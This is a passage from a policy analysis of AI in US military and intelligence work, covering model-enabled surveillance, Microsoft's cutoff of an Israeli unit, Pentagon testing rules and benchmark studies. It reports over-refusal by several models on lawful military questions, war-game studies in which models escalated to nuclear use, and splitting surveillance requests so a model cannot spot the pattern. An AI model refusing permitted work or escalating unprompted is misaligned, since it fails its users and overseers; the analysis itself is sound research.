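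A model's training offers less protection here than against requests such as those for help with a chemical weapon, because the agency could send the records one person at a time. Each request would look like an ordinary request to summarize a file, and the model would have no way to detect that it was one of 100,000.

### Whether AI changes what lawful data can reveal

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. One reason is the cost of labor. If an analyst needed four hours to build each of the 100,000 profiles in the example, the work would take 400,000 hours, or about a year for 200 analysts. Few agencies would spend that much on people they don't suspect of anything. A model could do most of that work, removing a practical limit on surveillance that lawmakers never had to write into law.

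Faiza Patel has applied this concern to both purchased and intercepted data. In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warned that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argued that using the models on foreign intelligence erodes rules meant to protect Americans' civil liberties. For example, some rules restrict searches for a named American, but an analyst might ask a model a general question about a foreign target and receive information about an American without typing the person's name.

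ODNI has accepted part of the premise, writing in its 2024 rules that separating sensitive from non-sensitive data was "challenging" because data and the methods for drawing insights from them were expanding rapidly.

The reply is that elected officials and judges should decide what the government may do with such data. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* contains separate assessments of NSPM-11 by Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen argues that the dispute with Anthropic left open who has the authority to define unlawful surveillance, and he wants Congress to settle the question by writing the ban into law. Horowitz thinks NSPM-11's emphasis on human accountability is sound but will work only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

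The reply is right that Congress and the courts should set the rule for the whole country. A company's ban doesn't protect anyone from an agency that uses a competitor's model, and voters can't remove the company's executives. But few people can sue, because they rarely learn that an intelligence agency has profiled them, and Congress has moved slowly. In May the Senate committee rejected, 9–8, even a narrow amendment on intelligence contractors that collect and sell location data. A supplier that declines to sell for a disputed use in the meantime isn't overruling Congress, since the agency remains free to do the work another way.

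### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company says it has applied that principle in every country for more than two decades. In 2025, it enforced the ban against a military intelligence customer.

On August 6, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of phone calls from broad surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had worked with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). Microsoft had not discovered this use by monitoring its customer, Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency.

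Microsoft announced a review on August 15. Brad Smith, its president, described the method in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). The company examined its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the Israeli defense ministry's files, to respect customer privacy. Its records showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. The findings supported "elements of" The Guardian's report.

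On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not end its business with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

By then, the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It did so within days of the first article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an extract of The Guardian's later report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. Microsoft's decision stopped the unit from using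 some of the company's services, but it came seven weeks after the first article and so probably did not deprive the unit of the data.

A supplier can enforce a surveillance ban without reading a customer's data, but it needs some other evidence. Microsoft had billing and storage records because it ran the data center, and it also had reporting from a newspaper with inside sources. Anthropic has much less evidence with Claude Gov, because it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses it and cannot read the monitor's risk scores. Employees who expose a classified American program also risk prosecution, so leaks are a poor substitute for monitoring.

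NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling AI systems that personnel depend on, so a US agency's supplier would also find it harder to respond as Microsoft did. The supplier might still be able to complain, sue or decline to renew the contract, but it could lose other government business if it cut off the service. A contract could help by requiring the agency's auditors to certify how many Americans' records the model had processed, without revealing whose they were.

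### Federal rules on intelligence agencies' AI

President Biden set out the first detailed policy in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-25. Its companion, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), covered AI used in national security systems. EPIC explains that it prohibited certain uses, identified "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk.

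Neither NSM-25 nor the framework seems to have survived. In section 3(f) of NSPM-11, published by the White House, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. Other rules remain, though their status is less certain.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Bearing on surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 (October 2024) | Rescinded | Called for protecting privacy and civil liberties |
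| AI framework (October 2024) | Almost certainly rescinded | Banned some uses and required scrutiny of others |
| ODNI rules on purchased data (2024) | No known repeal | Require approval and privacy analysis before purchase |
| ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505 (January 2025) | No known repeal, but partly based on rescinded rules | Requires audits, privacy safeguards and guidance on Americans' data |
| Section 6602 of the 2026 defense act (December 2025) | In force | Requires agencies to track whether their AI is lawful and effective |
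| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | In force | Bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the hardest to assess. ODNI issued it three days before Biden left office, and the Trump administration later kept it with technical amendments. Its requirements for audits and human accountability rest on older laws and orders, so NSPM-11 does not obviously affect them. But ICD 505 relied on the 2024 framework for its list of restricted uses. ODNI could argue that those restrictions continue as part of its own directive, or that they ended with the framework.

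ICD 505 also required further guidance on using AI to analyze information about Americans, which is what the agency in the example wants to do. It is unclear whether ODNI has issued that guidance. In a notice on its website, since archived, ODNI said it was reviewing its policies "for compliance with Executive direction."

Congress made some duties harder to withdraw. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires agency heads to evaluate both purchased and internally developed AI for qualities including efficacy, safety and lawfulness. This gives the reliability hypothesis some support, though Congress set no standard that the AI must meet. The section also requires model contract terms to help agencies avoid dependence on one supplier's proprietary technology, but it doesn't require any terms on surveillance.

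NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little protection in the example, because the agency's lawyers consider the profiles lawful. Trump also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by September 3. No such policy appears to be public, and any limits in the annex would be secret.

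## How the military tests systems, and whether it tests AI models that way

Congress has told intelligence agencies to evaluate whether their AI works but has set no standard that a model must meet. The armed forces have had detailed rules for testing weapons for decades. Those rules are the best reason to expect defense buyers to be more demanding than consumers. If the Pentagon applied them to frontier models, a supplier would have to show that its model worked before troops relied on it.

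### The steps for a conventional weapon

In 1983, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to oversee weapons testing, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress.

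Suppose the Army wants a new anti-tank missile. It starts by writing testable requirements, such as hitting a moving vehicle two kilometers away with 90% of shots, by day or night. Engineers from the manufacturer and the program office then do developmental testing to find out whether the missile meets its specifications, and they fix what they can. They control the conditions, and the people firing usually know the missile well.

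In operational testing, ordinary soldiers fire the missile in realistic conditions, perhaps in bad weather and against an opposing force trying to hide. An Army test organization separate from the program office runs these trials. The trials can expose problems that engineers miss, such as a switch that soldiers can't work while wearing gloves.

If the missile is on DOT&E's oversight list, the office also reviews the test plan, analyzes the results and writes its own report on whether the missile is effective, suitable for ordinary units, survivable and lethal. The law requires DOT&E to assess, before mass production, whether weapons are ready for combat, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. DOT&E can't cancel a program, but it reports its findings to people with that authority.

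A system that connects to a military network also needs an authorization to operate, which an official grants after reviewing the system's security and accepting the remaining risk. The review covers hacking and data leaks, so a model could pass it and still misread a radar image.

Autonomous weapons go through an extra review under Directive 3000.09. In the 2023 version, senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals, with the research chief joining the first and the acquisition chief the second. Testers have to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" and finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must break off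 the attack or get input from its operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, the Pentagon has to test it again.

The directive exempts cyber capabilities and unarmed systems. A frontier model that only ranks possible targets for an officer to approve would therefore probably not need the senior review, even though its mistakes could get people killed. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need, although the Pentagon must now notify Congress of waivers.

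### How many trials it takes to show reliability

The drones in the earlier example have to tell an armored vehicle from a school bus. Let *R* be the probability that they get it right in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the drones meet a required *R* choose enough trials that drones falling short would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

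*R*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*R*)

For 99% reliability the answer is 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials.

| Reliability to show | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure during testing also increases the number of trials needed. To show 99% reliability with one failure, testers need 473 trials.

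A contract that included this test would also push the supplier to build drones considerably more reliable than the stated requirement. Drones that were exactly 99% reliable would have only a 5% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure, while drones that were 99.9% reliable would have a 74% chance.

The armed forces can rarely afford to fire 299 missiles. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the office learns more from fewer shots. Testers choose combinations of conditions that make each trial as informative as possible, and they combine data from separate events. Because live testing of every combat scenario is "simply not feasible", they also use computer simulations and check the predictions against physical tests.

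Trials of a language model take much less time and labor. A computer can run 2,995 prompts in a day. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes about 500 hours, or a little over three weeks for four people. A serious accuracy test could therefore fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models if the questions and experts were ready beforehand.

Even 99% accuracy may be a low standard for a model with many users. If each of the three million people with access to GenAI.mil asked one question a day, a model that was right 99% of the time would give 30,000 wrong answers daily. Most of these errors would do little harm in routine office work, but the same error rate could be unacceptable for identifying targets.

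### Why the arithmetic is weaker for language models

The formula assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers might write 30 questions and phrase each one ten ways to get 300 trials. If the model's success depends mainly on the question, they have effectively run only 30 trials, and a perfect score supports a claim of about 90% reliability instead of 99%.

The test prompts also have to match what people will ask. A model that does well on tidy English reports may do badly when an analyst pastes in a garbled radio transcript. Soldiers also use a missile in many conditions, but always for roughly the same job. On a general-purpose portal, one person may be translating an intercept while another checks a budget, and a good score on one task is little evidence of how the model will do on the other. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*,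 Lugo and Davis (2026) describe exhaustive testing of AI as infeasible because its behavior can vary with both the input and the operating conditions.

Random trials measure how often a system fails on average, but an enemy will search for the particular input that makes it fail. A model that mishandles one document in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing a 299-trial test. An enemy who learns which wording causes the failure can put that wording in every document the model is likely to read.

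Enemies also adapt to missiles, such as by using decoys, which is why operational tests include an opposing force. But text is easy to copy, so once an attack on an AI model works, an enemy can repeat it thousands of times. Testers can hire specialists to attack the model before an enemy does, but no one can calculate a reliability percentage from the weaknesses they find without knowing how many they missed.

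New versions weaken the inference further, because the 299 successes were with the old model, and its replacement may be better on average but worse at the one task a unit cares about. Showing 99.9% reliability for a new release every month would take 35,940 trials a year for each task. Testers could reuse their questions, but only if they kept them from the developer, who might otherwise train the next model on them.

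Testing is still worthwhile because rejecting a bad model takes far fewer trials than proving a good one. If a model gets ten of its first 50 answers wrong, testers can conclude that it falls short of 99% without running another 249 trials.

### The Pentagon's testing rules for AI and software

The Pentagon has testing guidance written for AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a Navy engineering officer, describes a 2024 DOT&E manual that requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model might score well by memorizing the answers. The Pentagon can't easily check what a frontier developer trained on, since the training data may include much of the public internet, but it can write new questions or draw them from classified files the developer has never seen.

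The manual doesn't set a common pass mark. Courtney found that each service decides how many trials are enough, which statistical methods are acceptable and which attacks testers must try. If the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts engine failures, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers wouldn't have to look at the Air Force's evidence. A supplier can therefore face repeated testing with no single clear standard to meet.

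Congress tried to address this in the 2026 defense act, signed on December 18, 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. It is unclear whether the team has produced any standards that a supplier would have to meet.

#### Where software can avoid the usual steps

The Pentagon buys most custom software through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules it introduced in 2020 because its older process was too slow. Lugo and Davis describe two phases. In planning, a program office writes strategies for testing, cybersecurity and support. In execution, it releases a basic version early and then updates it repeatedly, ideally under a continuous security authorization so that each update doesn't need a new one.

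The pathway requires testing but has no natural point for one decisive test. The law requires a missile program to undergo operational testing before deciding whether to start mass production. Software has no equivalent decision because copies cost almost nothing. Programs on the pathway also generally don't count as major defense acquisition programs, the main group to which that law applies. DOT&E can still put a software program on its oversight list if it has the staff and the inclination.

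To test how well the pathway suits AI, Lugo and Davis invented an AI program and a conventional software program and traced both through the planning decisions. They concluded that the rules were a workable basis for testing AI, but found weak or missing instructions on when to retrain a model, what to do when its performance declines, and how to trace its origins. A program office that replaces one model with another might therefore have to decide for itself how much testing to repeat. Directive 3000.09 is stricter on this point, but it covers only weapons. The study compared written rules, so it can't show how often real programs skip a useful test.

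Another route is the "middle tier", for systems that a service can prototype or field within about five years. DOT&E staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO did not report that any service had done so. As of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the Warren letter.

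The Pentagon might start using a frontier model without having to write the formal requirements and test plan that a weapons program needs. An office can buy access to a commercial service, or a developer can supply a prototype under an agreement like those of July 2025. Officials may still test the model in either case.

### Speed and the January memorandum

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum called on the Department of War to "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities, including security authorizations and "test and evaluation and certification". He probably regarded the testing rules themselves as blockers, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though taken literally the wording could also mean clearing obstacles to testing.

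Hegseth backed that view by creating a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can't cancel the operational testing that the law requires for major weapons, but it can apparently waive steps that exist only in Pentagon instructions, which include much of the guidance on testing AI. Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office to report on how quickly the department's main AI projects deploy their systems, but did not ask for a matching report on errors.

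The 30-day target is hard to meet even without accuracy tests. Courtney reported that security authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer, and the Army may need a separate authorization for each place it uses a system. Hegseth wanted officials to accept one another's authorizations to save time. Courtney thought the new board would help only case by case, after a delay had occurred.

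There is a good argument that adopting new models quickly can reduce mistakes. If the model in use gets 4% of answers wrong and a new one gets 2% wrong, staff who wait six months for testing will see twice as many errors in that time as they would with the new model. Hegseth wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". For office work, the benefit of an early update may well exceed the risk. The argument is weaker where one failure can kill someone, or where nobody has checked that the new model is better at the specific job.

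Hegseth proposed to learn from "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators "within days not years." As in operational testing, the intended users would try the system on real work, and three million of them would run far more trials than any test team could. But these trials would happen after the Pentagon had fielded the model, and users who don't know the right answer can't report a mistake that looks correct. Ordinary use would be evidence of reliability only if someone checked a random sample of the answers.

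Hegseth accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment", the opposite of what the reliability hypothesis predicts. But he was addressing the whole department, and he left the law on weapons testing and Directive 3000.09 in place.

### Testing of GenAI.mil and classified models

The GenAI.mil portal would need a security authorization to run on Pentagon networks. It is unclear what testing the Pentagon did to measure how accurate the portal's models are on military work, or whether independent testers took part. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to give staff access "at all classification levels" but set no test for the portal to pass.

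DOT&E's latest annual report has no entry for GenAI.mil among the department-wide programs. The report covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil that December, so the omission doesn't show that the portal went untested. The next report should be more informative if DOT&E makes it public.

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude on classified networks before operational use. But it is unclear how many trials they ran, what score a model needed to pass or whether any version failed.

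Pentagon officials complained in the litigation about refusals and possible hidden limits, so they had reason to test whether Claude would do what users asked. Such a test supports the permissiveness hypothesis if it measures only refusals, and the reliability hypothesis if it also measures wrong answers. Testers could measure both with the same 299 prompts by marking each response as a refusal, an error or a correct answer.

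### Cuts to the independent testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to eliminate functions that the law did not require or that duplicated work elsewhere. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, including that of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data.

| Measure | Before | After |
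|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian positions | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |
| Annual budget | $336.1 million (enacted for fiscal 2026) | $112.4 million (requested for fiscal 2027) |

The staffing and oversight figures come from GAO. Warren's letter, citing a different page of the same audit, gives the original number of positions as 126, so the cut may have been deeper than the table shows. Staffing partly recovered, but unevenly: by January 2026, the cyber assessment team had nine of its original ten positions, while the land warfare team had five of 19.

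Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they didn't know well, and that the Pentagon was now more likely to deliver weapons with undocumented faults. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on the support contract, and they had less secure space for classified work. Staff who lost colleagues have an interest in stressing the harm, and GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the office now has about half its former staff to cover about two-thirds as many programs as before.

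Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, presented the changes more favorably in the annual report, writing that DOT&E had kept its independence and was working to combine the separate rounds of testing by contractors, developers and military users. Combined testing can uncover a fault while it is still cheap to fix. But it also makes independent evaluators rely more on data from people who want the program to succeed, and a smaller office has less time to check that data.

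The proposed cut for 2027 is to DOT&E's funding rather than its positions. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), its table of research and testing budgets, lists a request of 67% less for DOT&E than Congress provided for 2026. The Pentagon's total request for research, development and testing rose by 63%. DOT&E would get 33 cents of every $1,000 in that total, down from $1.60. Each remaining evaluator would have far more new technology to examine.

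#### What Congress did

In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain the cuts and pointed to a growing need for independent testing (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). House and Senate negotiators later agreed to give Pentagon test activities, including DOT&E, $336 million for 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. They also criticized the staff cuts, in what a news story carried by ArcaMax described as a formal warning without legal force.

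The 2026 defense act went further by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money each year for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Four months after it became law, the Pentagon asked for a third of the office's previous budget. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote in August that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had neither justified the reorganization nor delivered the analysis of its effects that Congress had ordered. Officials could argue that the office needs less money because it is smaller and has fewer tasks.

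Congress thus protected the office's funding for a year but did not restore its staff. A Senate committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would give DOT&E new duties over autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It is unclear whether that provision has become law or how much money Congress will provide for 2027.

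By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the protest from Warren and Norcross. According to POGO, the Pentagon called the removal a "proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. POGO found that the files were still online in mid-August without links to them, and it posted its own copies. The law still requires an unclassified report to Congress, but without a public one, AI companies and outside researchers would have trouble learning whether military testers had found a problem with a model.

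### What consumers and businesses require

Consumers ask for almost nothing before using a product. They accept the developer's standard terms, which typically promise no particular level of accuracy, and stop using the product if it disappoints them. Hegseth's funding rule takes a similar approach at the Pentagon, though it counts mission impact as well as usage.

Business customers usi­ally ask for more. A large company may try a model on its own documents before buying, and demand security audits, limits on what the developer does with its data, and a guarantee that the service will be available. Developers guarantee correct answers much less often, because they can't control what customers ask. An ordinary Pentagon office using a chatbot seems to be in a similar position, with stricter security requirements but no known accuracy standard.

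Some civilian buyers must meet tougher rules. In 2011, US bank regulators told banks that people who neither develop nor use a model should validate it, even if it comes from an outside supplier. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI medical devices before companies may sell them. In both fields, the required evidence depends on how much harm a mistake could do, as it does when the Pentagon buys an autonomous weapon.

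The Pentagon's rules are least demanding, relative to the possible harm, for software that advises people who use weapons. Before a missile goes into mass production, its manufacturer has to let soldiers fire it under independent supervision. If a frontier model suggests where to aim the missile, the model's developer may have to pass only a security review and whatever accuracy tests the purchasing office chooses to run.

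## Reliability in use: errors, refusals and experiments

An officer who calls a model reliable may mean that it carries out every lawful order, or that it doesn't act when the result would be wrong. For example, an officer might ask a model to list buildings to strike when the only intelligence on one of them is ten years old. The model would follow the order by listing that building, but it might prevent a disaster by stopping to ask someone to check the building first.

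This section calls these two qualities compliance and accuracy. They usually go together, since a correct summary of a report is also what the user asked for, but they can conflict when a model refuses a request. A buyer who wants compliance sees any refusal of a lawful request as a fault, while a buyer who wants accuracy sees a refusal as a safeguard when the answer would have been wrong.

In the Anthropic dispute, the company was concerned about accuracy. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, but that the "basic unpredictability" of today's models ruled out taking humans completely out of the loop, Fortune (2026) reported. The D.C. Circuit was concerned about compliance, specifically that Claude might not perform when troops needed it.

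### When a refusal is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a model's answer would be wrong, *E* the harm a wrong answer would do, and *D* the cost of the delay if the model refuses. Answering has an expected cost of *pE*, so refusing is better when

*p* > *D* / *E*

If a wrong budget figure takes an hour to fix and a refusal wastes 20 minutes, the model should refuse only when its chance of being wrong is more than one in three. If bombing the wrong building is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the model should refuse when the chance of error exceeds 0.01%. Delay can also kill, for example when a missile is approaching a ship. If waiting would do half as much harm as a mistake, the model should answer unless it is more likely to be wrong than right.

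The formula assumes that nobody catches the error before it does harm. It also shows that refusals are useful only if the model refuses more often as its answers become less trustworthy or more dangerous. If it refuses because a prompt contains an alarming word, the user is delayed and gets little protection.

The commercial Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 seem to have been unhelpful. A public health agency might ask how a dangerous germ spreads through the air, which someone planning an attack would also want to know. To address this, Anthropic adapted the model to suit the agency's "mission and expertise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During the contract talks, the company told the Pentagon that the issue was "now almost resolved".

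The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the company had introduced the limits maliciously or even negligently. There is also no sign that the refusals saved the agency from a mistake. The CDC needed more compliance, and its supplier provided it without a dispute over contract terms.

### Refusals and errors on military questions

Published refusal rates on military questions range from zero to 98%, depending mostly on how researchers chose the questions.

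The highest refusal rates come from FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model was likely to refuse. The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions. A separate model sorted the suspected refusals into types, such as a flat refusal or a vague reply that avoided the question. The table shows some of the results.

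| Model | Answered | Refused | Other (evasive, blank or lacked information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% | 3.6% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.0% |

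Claude answered more of these questions than the OpenAI and Google models in the table, even though the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI and Google. The government versions may behave differently, but the result suggests that a company's contract terms are a poor guide to how often its model refuses. EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tuned for military work, refused almost exactly as often as the original, so teaching a model about the military evidently doesn't make it less likely to refuse questions on the subject.

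The test has serious limits. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models and so benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable. They wanted questions that models would refuse, so their refusal rates don't show how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal day. They also counted wrong answers as answers, so the test measured only compliance.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities with 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the law of war, training material on the rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. One question, which tests the rule against excessive civilian harm, is when a unit may attack a target if it expects to kill 15 civilians. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them.

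Wrong answers were a much bigger problem than refusals on this test. Across 21 models, average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, and most refused none. Claude 4.5 Haiku missed about 36 questions, at most six of them because it refused to answer.

Even the best models did worse on the treatment of prisoners and on moral reasoning than on clear-cut rules. Johns and colleagues also found that ordinary military words such as "engage" triggered some refusals. They call for "calibrated refusals", in which a model answers lawful requests and declines prohibited ones. Such a model would satisfy a buyer who wants compliance with lawful orders, but it could still give a confident wrong answer to a lawful question.

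The questions had three options each, so random guessing would get about a third of them right. Many of the models were small or old, and none faced an enemy trying to deceive it. Identifying the rule on civilian casualties is also much easier than working out how many civilians are in a building.

### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested frontier models more thoroughly on nuclear crises than on everyday military work. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two 2024 war-game studies that prompted much of this research. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

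Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation randomly replaced some of the models' choices with more violent ones to imitate accidents.

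At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. It was restrained in games with no time limit and lost all four it played against other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its caution.

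Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The countries were fictional, and 21 games is a small sample. A game with a winner may also encourage aggression that a model advising a real officer would not show. Both times GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action, which a simulated accident then escalated.

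*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, tested whether models give the same advice when asked again. It began with 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them crises in which a country has to decide how far to escalate. Changing which country was deciding and adding sentences to some versions turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

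All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An officer who asked only once couldn't tell that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

Models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

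Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. The scenarios have no agreed right answers, so Jensen and colleagues could measure a model's consistency but not its accuracy. They also had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another too. Part of the inconsistency came from a setting that lets the models' answers vary. The fixed options left out choices such as asking for more information, which a good adviser might often recommend.

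Refusals were very rare in this experiment. GPT-5.2 refused 95% of the veterans' questions but almost always answered here, even though one of the options in a crisis was to launch a nuclear attack. Most likely, its training makes it refuse requests for practical detail about weapons or violence, and an abstract question about strategy contains little such detail. If so, its refusals depend more on how a request looks than on how much harm a bad answer could do, which makes them a poor safeguard by the formula's standard.

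### Targeting and intelligence analysis

No published trial appears to have tested a frontier model on targeting support or intelligence analysis with realistic military data, though the Pentagon may have run such a trial in secret. A good trial would give the model a mix of current and outdated records on sites whose real use the testers knew. The testers would count the civilian sites it wrongly listed as targets, the military sites it missed and the requests it refused, then compare its results with those of human analysts.

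Project Maven's software correctly identified objects in images about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. These figures are for older technology and don't directly measure the reliability of language models.

Air Force Times also described an experimental Air Force targeting system from 2021 that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. A model can use the refusal formula to decline the right requests only if it estimates its chance of error accurately, and this system would have put *p* at 10% when the true figure was 75%.

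### AI models in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the death toll at 175 or more, most of them children. A United Nations mission later counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

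Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and said humans approved the strike. His statement did not name Claude.

The evidence for Claude's role in the Iran war comes from press reports. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reported that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude and other tools to generate targets, rank them and help match weapons to them. Emil Michael has since said publicly that Maven switched from Claude to other models, which confirms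 that Maven once used Claude but not what Claude did in Iran.

| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| US forces used AI to help pick targets in Iran | Cooper's statement |
| Central Command used Claude in the war | Press reports with unnamed sources |
| US forces hit the school | Preliminary military finding, reported through unnamed officials |
| Outdated intelligence contributed | Preliminary finding and later press reports |
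| Maven recommended the school as a target | Bloomberg report |
| Claude helped select the school | None |

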